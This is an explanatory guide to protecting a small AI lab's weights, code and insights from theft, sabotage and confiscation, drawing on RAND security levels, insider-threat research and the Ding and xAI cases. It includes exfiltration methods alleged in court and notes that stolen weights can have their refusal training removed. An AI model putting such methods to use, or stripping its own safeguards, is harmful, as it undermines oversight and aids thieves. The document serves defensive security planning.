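# How a small AI research organisation can protect its work from sabotage, theft and government confiscation

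## What a small AI project can lose, and to whom

A small AI research organisation is a company, charity or university group, usually of a few dozen people at most, that builds its own artificial intelligence systems. Nearly everything of value it has is information, which it can lose through theft, sabotage or confiscation. Theft means copying the work without permission. Sabotage means deliberately damaging the project's code, data, models or ability to work. Confiscation covers three things a government may do: take the work (seizure), order the organisation to hand it over or put it to use (compulsion), or forbid its use or publication (prohibition).

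A thief or saboteur may be an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access, including contractors and interns. In a small group, most insiders can reach most things. The person who writes the training code may also pay the cloud bill and keep the passwords. A large company can give those jobs to different people and have a security department oversee them, but a group of a dozen usually has nobody working on security full-time.

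The running example is an invented laboratory with twelve staff, a board of five and one office. It rents its large computers from a cloud provider. Its one important possession is an unreleased model with 70 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 140 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

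### The things worth taking

The weights are the easiest asset to picture, but they depend on several others. The laboratory also has its staff, code, training data, accounts with the cloud provider, and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to everything else). It also has algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, some of which are written down and some of which exist only in people's heads.

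*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) describes the many places where an attack can start. Its example is GPT-3, the OpenAI language model whose paper had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the model. The code runs on cloud machines with many components. One of these, the Linux kernel, is the core of the operating system and has more than 20 million lines of code. A malicious browser plug-in on one laptop could leak the source code. The invented laboratory has fewer laptops than OpenAI had, but it has all the same layers.

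The same two writers consider people the weakest part of most computing systems. An attacker can trick a developer into typing a password into a fake login page, take over the phone number that receives login codes, or talk a help desk into resetting an account. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, raised the possibility that someone would extort information from researchers.

Algorithmic insights spread even when nobody steals them. Bergal observed that small teams follow close behind large organisations and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources, partly because machine-learning researchers expect one another to publish. She also worried that an organisation that becomes more secretive will find it harder to recruit. A twelve-person laboratory deciding which of its techniques to withhold is in an awkward position, because it probably depends on techniques that others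 published.

### Three kinds of damage

Ladish and Heim use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of information security, which covers unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. Security engineers usually sort such harms under three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without its owners' knowledge. Availability means that the owners can use it when they need it.

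Theft breaches confidentiality but can leave integrity and availability intact, so a victim may never notice it because the file is still there and still works. Sabotage damages integrity when someone quietly changes the training data, and availability when someone deletes the weights or locks the staff out. Confiscation can affect all three properties. The laboratory loses availability if officers take the only disks and confidentiality if they read them, and an order to alter the model compromises its integrity. A ban on use is narrower, since the laboratory keeps its files but is not allowed to use them.

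For each asset the three kinds of damage look rather different.

| Asset | Someone copies or reads it | Someone alters it | The laboratory loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A stranger can run the model, and no one can recall the copy | The model behaves differently, and the numbers themselves give little away | Without a backup, the laboratory pays for training again |
| Code | A rival skips months of engineering | A hidden fault passes into every later training run | Often recoverable, because developers keep copies |
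| Training data | A rival gets the benefit of the collecting and cleaning | The model learns from corrupted examples | The collecting and cleaning start over |
| Algorithmic insights | Others catch up, with no trace of how | False results in the notes mislead later research | The one person who understood a method leaves |
| Computing accounts | An intruder sees whatever the account stores | An intruder changes jobs or runs up the bill | Training stops the same day |
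| Credentials | An intruder can pass for a member of staff | The staff cannot log in | Encrypted files stay shut for good |
| People | A researcher talks, willingly or under pressure | A researcher starts to act for someone else | Illness, resignation or arrest |

Protecting one property can weaken another. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another city protects availability but gives a thief another copy to steal. Keeping only one copy, on a locked machine, makes theft harder but leaves no backup. Choosing who has custody of an asset, meaning the power to read, copy, change, use or destroy it, involves the same kind of trade-off. Under central custody, one person, team or system holds that power alone, so one failure can be enough to lose everything. Dividing the power among several parties removes that weakness but adds more people who can make mistakes or refuse to cooperate.

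### The warning of 2007 and the quarrel of 2009

All of this assumes that somebody would think a small group worth attacking, which people have long debated. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early recipient of the warning. Its aim was a "Friendly" AI, which is what *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls a benevolent one. The institute operated openly. In September 2007 it held a public summit in San Francisco with about 600 people in the hall, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) in *Reason* magazine.

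That same year, a blogger using the name MichaelGR published a post called *Stealing Artificial Intelligence: A Warning for the Singularity Institute*. He restated the warning in November 2009 in the LessWrong discussion thread *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wrote that governments and other powerful organisations would notice when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) was nearly ready. They could spy on the researchers, steal the code before anyone had established that it was safe, and launch their own copy without the necessary care or understanding. He asked what the institute was doing about this.

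Two of the people who played down the danger, Michael Vassar and a commenter called alyssavance, spoke for the institute elsewhere in the thread. Vassar denied that an AGI would attract attention merely because it was nearly finished. He thought scientific breakthroughs had not worked that way in the past, and wrote that with AGI "the science IS the project." He made an exception for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, because it would probably take a huge engineering project even after the science was done.

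Alyssavance added that a government would send spies only if it believed two unlikely things: that an AI takeover was realistic, and that this particular institute could achieve it where so many others had failed. Powerful people constantly overlook important things, she argued, citing poorly guarded Russian nuclear weapons that private donors had to draw attention to in 2001. Jess Riedel replied that he could list a dozen cases where powerful organisations had noticed important things, so a few oversights proved very little.

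Another commenter, Johnicholas, called the fear of stolen ideas a "crank trope", arguing that the institute was a tiny part of the world's research effort and was far more likely to be behind everyone else than ahead. He later explained that he wanted people to weigh both the danger that others would take their ideas and the danger that a group which shut itself away would slow its own work. The second danger is real for any small laboratory, because secrecy deprives it of advice, recruits and corrections whether or not anyone tries to steal its ideas.

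RobQ, who said he worked in cyber security, answered that foreign governments and ordinary criminals broke into American companies' systems every day. Vassar replied that theft of abstract ideas is much rarer. Apple and Microsoft took ideas from Xerox that Xerox had neglected for years. The two men were mostly talking about different assets. Intruders do take files in quantity, and inventors often cannot get anyone to listen to a general idea. A laboratory can reasonably worry a great deal about theft of its weights and rather less about theft of its research philosophy.

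In his own defence, MichaelGR cited nuclear espionage. He argued that if a group builds something that could upset every power structure in the world, it would be surprising if nobody spied on it, or did worse. He accused his critics of inconsistency for treating AGI as the most important thing in the world and also as something no outsider would care about. Those views can be consistent, because a thing can be important long before officials recognise that it is. He argued more convincingly that preparation could not wait for the first sign of interest, because nobody knew when AGI would come and a team might get few chances to recover from a security mistake. Vladimir Nesov thought it was too early to start on the problem, and doubted that the institute would be directly involved in programming the eventual system.

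Nick Tarleton raised a sharper objection. He asked why an organisation that understood enough to want the code, but too little to handle it safely, would not already have a bigger and more careless project of its own. This was a strong objection in 2009, but it is weaker when the target is a file of trained weights, which a thief or buyer can use even if they could never have produced it. They only need to know that the file is valuable and where to rent computers.

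An organisation that exists to make money loses something in any theft, but one that exists to make AI safe has to ask what the new holder, whether a burglar or a government, will do with the work. Yudkowsky kept most of his real progress private, and a commenter under the video answers to the *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* wondered why, since an altruist should presumably be pleased if a thief finished a provably safe AI first. The commenter then suggested one possible answer, that the same ideas might help someone build an unsafe system.

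### From theft to sabotage between states

Most of the sceptics' premises have not held up. Vassar expected AGI to escape notice because building it would take science but not a vast engineering effort. AI development has since become a vast engineering effort, and according to Ladish and Heim, AI companies had raised $216.6 billion in investment by 2022. They also strengthen the old argument about whether states would notice AGI, by arguing that a state's decision to spy depends on what its officials believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Officials can read the same arguments about AGI as everyone else.

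States have targeted many companies in a promising industry before. Ladish and Heim cite Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. Attackers don't have to be states, though. The people who took over prominent Twitter accounts in 2020 by manipulating a few employees were probably teenagers, and there were early hints that the group that broke into the chip designer Nvidia were teenagers too. The research organisation RAND has since sorted attackers into classes that range from amateurs to the most capable states. A small laboratory can expect to do little on its own against the most capable states. A reader who had worked at two of the largest technology companies commented under Ladish and Heim's essay that stopping a nation-state probably takes help from another one.

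The 2009 thread was mainly about theft, though MichaelGR did mention that someone might derail a project. In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made sabotage central to the argument. It proposed that rival states would sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects, and that the expectation of this would hold them all back. Eric Schmidt, the second author, used to run Google, so the idea that AI is a matter for spies was by then no longer confined to the fringe.

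Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They start with a state racing to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the state loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a motive to stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so fairly easily, by means ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A state that foresees this will not try to build superintelligence first. They claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

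The argument does not fully support that last claim. Motive and means make sabotage plausible, but deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is building and to judge correctly when it has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, since they ask for clearly communicated steps of escalation and more openness about data centre activity. They are also writing about a state's bid for dominance, which a twelve-person laboratory with a 70-billion-parameter model is not making. By Alyssavance's second test, the laboratory still has some protection, because an attacker has to believe that this group in particular has something worth the trouble.

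This protection is weaker than it looks, though. The laboratory's rented computers may be in the same building as a project that a foreign state does want to stop, and an attack on that project could damage them too. Covert sabotage of a training run would look much like the ordinary bugs a small team often has. The laboratory's own government is also a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that superintelligence is unavoidably a national security matter and that attempts to keep governments out will not change this. An official who agrees, and who comes to think the laboratory's model matters, has a reason to want control of it, whether or not the law would allow it.

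## Deciding what to protect, how strongly and in what order

A laboratory of twelve people cannot protect everything against every attacker, so it has to set priorities. It can do this in four steps: list its assets, identify the attackers each one is likely to draw, choose a level of protection for each asset, and decide which protections to pay for first. The board should approve the result, because some of these choices mean accepting that a sufficiently determined attacker will succeed.

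Besides naming each asset, the list has to record where every copy is, who can reach it, how long the asset would take to replace, and what a stranger could do with it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief can take a badly guarded copy however well the main one is protected. Weights that a researcher left on a test machine and forgot would be such a copy.

The list should also show which assets give access to others. The cloud account, for instance, needs at least as much protection as the most valuable file in it.

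### Five classes of attacker

Because nobody can name every possible attacker, RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. It pairs each class with a security level, a set of protections that should defeat attacks in that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five classes.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples | Matching level |
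|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1 can likely stop them |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far less | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop them |
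| 4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most of their standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

The budgets can mislead because each covers a single operation, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for much less than they cost to develop. RAND also estimates that the most capable states can each mount class 4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a laboratory could face one without being any state's top priority.

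RAND put insiders in class 3 with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, though the particular measures only partly overlap. An unhappy researcher doesn't have a million dollars or nine accomplices, but already has a working login and knows where the weights are.

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A small laboratory could therefore complete everything on the level 2 list and still have no planned defence against the twelve insiders who can do it the most harm.

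### How RAND arrived at the levels

For its 2024 study of the theft of weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion). They included 14 senior or security staff from frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models), six government security specialists and two experts on insiders. The researchers listed 38 routes to the weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and looked for a real case of each.

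The experts then helped to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with level 1 security. RAND generally put the defence against a route into the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 for that route, and adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension of the earlier study to algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. They held eight interviews and consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written answers. They counted 44 routes, 38 of them from the earlier study. The six additions include former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and skilled questioners who draw an idea out of a researcher in conversation. A researcher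 can explain a training trick in a few sentences but could not recite 70 billion weights.

Both studies rest on expert judgement. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Neither study compared break-ins at organisations that met a level with those at organisations that did not. The lower levels are therefore a good checklist, but the advice for the upper levels is closer to informed opinion.

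The levels also cover only some of the threats to the laboratory. Both studies are mainly about confidentiality, so a laboratory could reach a high level and still be unable to recover deleted weights or notice altered ones. The studies also barely cover confiscation. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would steal weights in secret, and it warned that organisations would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations.

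Finally, RAND had very large models in mind, with weights measured in terabytes. Files that large are harder to steal if the owner limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, but the laboratory's 140 GB file would take about 39 hours, short enough to finish over a weekend.

### Choosing a level for each asset

A sensible first step is to ask what a thief could do with the asset. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which sets a RAND-style security level for each dangerous ability a model might have. The policy recommends level 2 for a model that gives a certain amount of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for one that considerably speeds up AI research, because a thief could use it to build still more powerful models.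 The developer also considers the cost of security, and stops at level 2 for models that could manipulate people, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have other defences.

The laboratory should also compare its model with the best one that is free to download. If the free model is as good, a thief gains very little by stealing the private one, and the laboratory can concentrate mostly on keeping its own copy intact.

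An organisation needs to decide separately how strongly to protect its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. They suggest asking how easy an insight is to explain, how many people need it for their work, where it is written down, whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product, and how long it will stay valuable. An important insight may be no harder to steal than a trivial one. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is a short idea, and workshop participants thought something like it could leak in an overheard phone call.

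The last of those questions allows a rough calculation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a secret technique that halves the laboratory's computing bill is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, so reorganising the whole laboratory for two years to protect it would make little sense.

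### Why levels 4 and 5 are out of reach

Level 4 for weights includes four independent layers of security, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a security team that can find unreported software flaws. It may also require changes to the data centre, but the invented laboratory only rents computers in someone else's. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add radio shielding, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships.

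In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" for anyone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what it would involve, concentrating on the parts that take years to prepare. It requires a network with no connection to the outside world, inside rooms built to the standards that the US government uses for secret intelligence. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping one such room open day and night would take 336 hours of attendance a week, or more than eight of the laboratory's twelve staff working full time.

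Money might not be enough to solve this. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can ever vet its staff well enough without government involvement. Their task force has about 100 people on its technical side alone, and hopes to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

Large companies have not reached level 5 either. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading laboratories were between finishing level 2 and being solidly at level 3. That estimate is now well over a year old. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below level 5.

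A laboratory that concludes its model needs level 4 can decide not to train the model, delete it, move it to a better-defended organisation, or ask a government for help and risk losing control of it. It shouldn't rely on buying better security. If it keeps the model anyway, level 3 is still worth having, because far more people can mount a $10,000 operation than a $10 million one.

### What security costs in research speed

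Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who disagreed about strong security generally did not deny either its cost or the need for it. They differed over whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organisation.

Two sources warn that strict security would seriously disrupt AI research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes government sites where staff may not bring in personal devices and may have to do without Slack or Zoom. It predicts that such rules would "severely impact" recruitment, retention and the speed of research in AI companies. Thiergart believes that the extreme division of information usual in US government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Her concession carries some weight because she is campaigning for more security.

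Competition makes the drawbacks of strong protection harder to accept. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic argues that some safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that keeps them alone may fall behind. Similarly, the developer that set levels by ability recommended level 4 for models that automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it.

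RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests an interface that lets researchers use the model without being able to copy the weights. A laboratory of twelve people already meets the strictest limit, but only because it is small.

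There is little evidence on how much security slows research. Both RAND studies collected opinions about lost productivity rather than measuring it. The 2026 study's table of participants lists only one person with expertise in AI research, so the people who would face the delays had little say. But AI companies have an obvious interest in calling security too burdensome.

A small laboratory can calculate for itself how much staff time a measure would take. For example, 15 minutes a day from each of twelve people adds up to 15 hours a week, or about 3% of their working time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to be a minimal burden and level 3 a noticeable one, so most of the disagreement about the burden concerns measures that the laboratory could not afford anyway.

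### Publishing instead of guarding

Some work is easier to publish than to guard. RAND left published models out of its study because securing one copy of something anyone can download has no value. Publication also protects against loss, because once people in many countries hold copies, the work survives even if the laboratory loses its own copy to a fire, a saboteur or a police raid.

However, nobody can recall a model once its weights have been released. Thiergart notes that a thief who has the weights can strip out the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads them legally can do the same. Someone may also circulate a doctored version under the laboratory's name, so the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, to let users check that their copy is genuine.

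Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that an organisation deciding whether to publish an insight consider whether it enables harm, whether others will soon find it anyway, what competitors are doing, and how it affects the pace of AI development. They take no position on which insights to publish, but they are especially wary of techniques for improving a model after training. These are often cheap, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is already public.

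The laboratory cannot take back what it has published, so it has good reason to wait when it is unsure about a dangerous ability. But while it waits, it has to guard the secret, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes, and a government may forbid publication. It can often publish a safety method or an evaluation while keeping the weights private.

### The laboratory's plan

The invented laboratory might settle on the following levels. They are illustrative judgements, and they cover theft only.

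| Asset | Attackers it plans for | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Crime groups and insiders | 3 | A thief can use them at once |
| Cloud accounts and credentials | Crime groups and insiders | 3 | They open everything else |
| Code | Professional hackers | 2 | Much of it follows published methods |
| Unpublished techniques | Professional hackers | 2 | Rivals may soon find them, and stricter rules would slow everyone |
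| Training data | Amateurs | 1 | Most of it is public, so tampering is the greater worry |
| Work awaiting publication | None | Backups only | The laboratory intends to give it away |

The laboratory should treat level 3 as an aim and not claim to have reached it. RAND's full list for that level includes attack tests by an elite outside team and security staff who have dealt with state-backed hackers. Even level 2 requires qualified people to be available at all times. The laboratory can buy some of this and should record the rest as known gaps.

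RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply, but to start early on anything that takes years. Neither study ranks the measures within a level, so the laboratory needs its own rule. It can start with the gaps an amateur could use, which the experts in the 2026 study say include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and compromised outside software. Spending heavily on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for ignoring another, so it makes sense to disable former contractors' logins before buying a second firewall.

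The laboratory has good reason to depart from RAND's order in two places. It should make backups in the first week, because losing the only copy of the weights would be as bad as any theft. It should also add some cheap protections against insiders before it completes level 2, such as a two-person rule, under which nobody can copy or delete the weights until a colleague approves.

The costs below are rough estimates for the invented laboratory and do not come from RAND.

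| Period | Measures | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Find every copy of the weights and delete the strays; issue physical security keys for logging in; close old accounts; search the code for passwords; turn on automatic updates; make an offline backup and practise restoring it | 8 staff-days and $3,000 |
| First quarter | Keep the weights on servers only, encrypted, and log all access; start the two-person rule; encrypt laptops; write procedures for departures and break-ins; list who needs each unpublished technique; pay an outsider to review the work | 50 staff-days and $30,000 |
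| First year | Build an interface that runs the model without releasing the file; add a second, independent layer of protection; check outside software and fix its versions; set alerts for unusual access; hire testers to attack with an employee's login | 140 staff-days and $150,000 |

The total is 198 staff-days. If each person works 220 days a year, that is about 7.5% of the laboratory's time, and most of it goes on level 3. The board should review the plan before work on level 3 starts, and whenever the model gains a new ability or someone leaves. If a rival releases an equally good model for free in the fourth month, the laboratory can cancel much of the last row and spend the time on research.

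## Hiring, supervising and parting with staff

The hypothetical laboratory's plan limits what one person can do with the weights, but whether anyone tries to misuse them depends partly on whom the laboratory hires, how it treats its staff and how it parts with them.

### What studies of insiders found

The best-known research is the 2005 *Insider Threat Study* of computer sabotage, by the US Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers examined 49 American cases from 1996 to 2002. According to the Secret Service, they deliberately chose only cases in which the insider mainly wanted to harm the organisation or a particular person.

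A bad experience at work triggered most of the attacks. Most of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried people around them, and most had planned ahead. Digital Insurance's *Profile of the Insider* reported that 59% were former employees or contractors when they attacked and that 86% held technical jobs. It also reported that just under a third had an arrest record, so a search of police records would have found nothing on the rest.

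These findings are less useful for spotting a saboteur in advance, because the study looked only at people who had attacked. Suppose one employee in 500 would ever attack, four in five attackers are openly hostile first, and one in ten other employees is openly hostile too. Then only about one in 63 hostile employees is a future attacker. These numbers are invented, but hostility would be weak evidence under any realistic ones. It is a good reason to ask someone what is wrong, but not to treat them as a suspect.

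The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Insider Threats* that the researchers could study only attacks that somebody had noticed, and that disruption is much easier to notice than theft. The researchers acknowledged that employers may keep quiet about insider attacks when the damage is small, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity.

The data are also old. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2008) later modelled 30 sabotage cases from a collection of 150 insider crimes, but CERT dates that whole collection to 1996–2002 as well. The newer evidence about AI companies is mostly opinion. In the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts consulted thought that all five classes of attacker could easily exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures. They also worried about employees accidentally giving away information in conversation or at conferences.

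### Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. While still at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company and then began founding another.

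The details of how Google missed this are allegations, mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Ding allegedly copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

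Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads when Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, it learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

On 20 August 2026 the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding received just under a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and an order to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. The Justice Department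 is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 28 August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. The available account of the case is still mostly xAI's. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July, the day of the last sale, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten note, at meetings where his criminal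 lawyer was present. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) also accuses him of breaching a certificate that he signed on leaving.

On 2 September a judge granted xAI a temporary restraining order against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to surrender devices and accounts for up to 14 days and barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. Such an order preserves the status quo while a case proceeds and does not establish liability. xAI separately sued OpenAI. In June 2026 the same judge permanently dismissed that case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

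### Before and after the job offer

A laboratory with twelve staff can confirm a candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, and speak to two former managers, including one it found itself. This takes perhaps a day of staff time per hire, and contractors and interns need the same checks. These checks would probably not have stopped Ding, whose alleged uploads of Google's files began three years after the company hired him.

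Deeper checks are more intrusive and face legal limits that vary by place. In the United States, an employer needs a candidate's written permission to buy a background report, and federal law forbids most private employers from using lie detectors. Many states and cities restrict questions about criminal records. Screening by nationality works poorly because hardly anyone of any nationality steals from an employer. It is also legally risky, since US immigration law generally forbids a firm of this size from rejecting citizens and many lawful residents because of their citizenship or national origin.

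Once someone starts, the laboratory can grant access by role. Perhaps three of the twelve need the weight file and two need to administer the cloud account. A new colleague can start with neither kind of access and receive it as the work requires, with an expiry date on each grant. Interns need limits too. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, interfered with the company's model training. People will wait longer for what they need, and some will take a refusal personally, so it helps to show everyone the access list and the reason for each entry.

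Limiting access by role cannot stop people from stealing material they need for their own work. According to the indictment, Google had restricted the documents Ding took to staff who needed them, and he was one of those staff.

Ding's contract with Google also barred outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but he allegedly told Google nothing about either Chinese company. The laboratory can ask everyone, including directors, to declare paid work, board seats, competing investments and foreign government funding once a year and whenever something changes. A dishonest person will declare nothing, but a false declaration is much easier to prove than a theft. The form should leave out friendships, religion and politics, which are private and often legally protected. Some American states also protect lawful activity outside working hours.

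### Complaints and whistleblowers

If a bad experience at work triggers most sabotage, a fair hearing for complaints ought to prevent some of it. The 2005 study did not test this inference, but a hearing takes little effort and is worth having anyway.

In a group of twelve, a complaint may well be about the founder, who is also everyone's manager. The laboratory therefore needs to let staff complain to people outside management, such as a non-executive director and an outside lawyer. It can promise to acknowledge each complaint within two working days and answer it within a month. It also has to protect anyone who complains in good faith from dismissal or quieter punishments, such as losing interesting work.

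The same route can bring in warnings that don't appear in any log. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew something that Google's security team did not. People are reluctant to accuse a workmate of a crime, but they might mention an odd request to a director they trust not to overreact.

A protected channel also gives worried researchers an alternative to copying files. Someone who believes the laboratory is hiding a dangerous test result may take the evidence home for fear that a manager will delete it. They have less reason to do so if the director can order administrators to preserve the records.

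Some staff will still take information outside the organisation, and the laboratory then has to decide whether they are whistleblowers or thieves. It can look at what they took, where they sent it and what they stood to gain. A whistleblower usually needs only a few documents about a particular wrong and takes them to a regulator, a lawyer or the board. Sending the whole code base to a competitor is hard to explain as whistleblowing. It counts in someone's favour if they raised the concern internally first, but failing to do so proves little if the only person they could have told was the one at fault.

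In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements loses the right to some damages. The immunity does not clearly cover a researcher who thinks a lawful project is reckless, so the laboratory might promise in its contracts not to punish staff for good-faith safety reports to the board.

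Some disputes involve both criticism and alleged theft. X Corp., Musk's social media company, dismissed an engineer, Yao Yue, after she criticised him online. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports that the company later accused her of taking six million lines of code to start her own company. Her criticism is not evidence of theft. When an employer dismisses a critic and then sues her, other staff are left unsure whether it is punishing the criticism or the alleged theft. The laboratory can avoid some of this confusion by having a director investigate the complaint and an outside examiner investigate the alleged copying.

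### Monitoring and the resentment it may cause

The laboratory should record who opens or copies the weights, who downloads unusual amounts of code and who changes access rights. Two people should receive alerts about this activity, so that no administrator is the only one monitoring their own account. The laboratory does not need to read private messages, record keystrokes or switch on cameras. These measures are far more intrusive, and a staff of twelve would have no time to review the results.

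US employers can usually monitor their own systems if they tell staff, and some states, including New York, require written notice. US labour law protects most employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, so searching their messages for signs of discontent could be illegal. European data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate.

A common objection to monitoring staff is that it causes the resentment it is meant to detect. The 2005 study gives this some support, because grievances motivated most of the sabotage and an employee who feels spied on has a new one. The objection applies less well to theft. xAI says it let Li sell his shares because it "valued his contributions", and Ding apparently wanted to build his own company. Neither man is known to have acted out of resentment, so kinder treatment might have made no difference.

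Logs were useful in both cases, but only after files had been copied. xAI says it found the copying after 17 days. Google had automated tools and human analysts, yet took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, he also called it systematic and brazen. If Google took that long to detect a feeble theft, a small laboratory shouldn't expect alerts to stop a careful thief.

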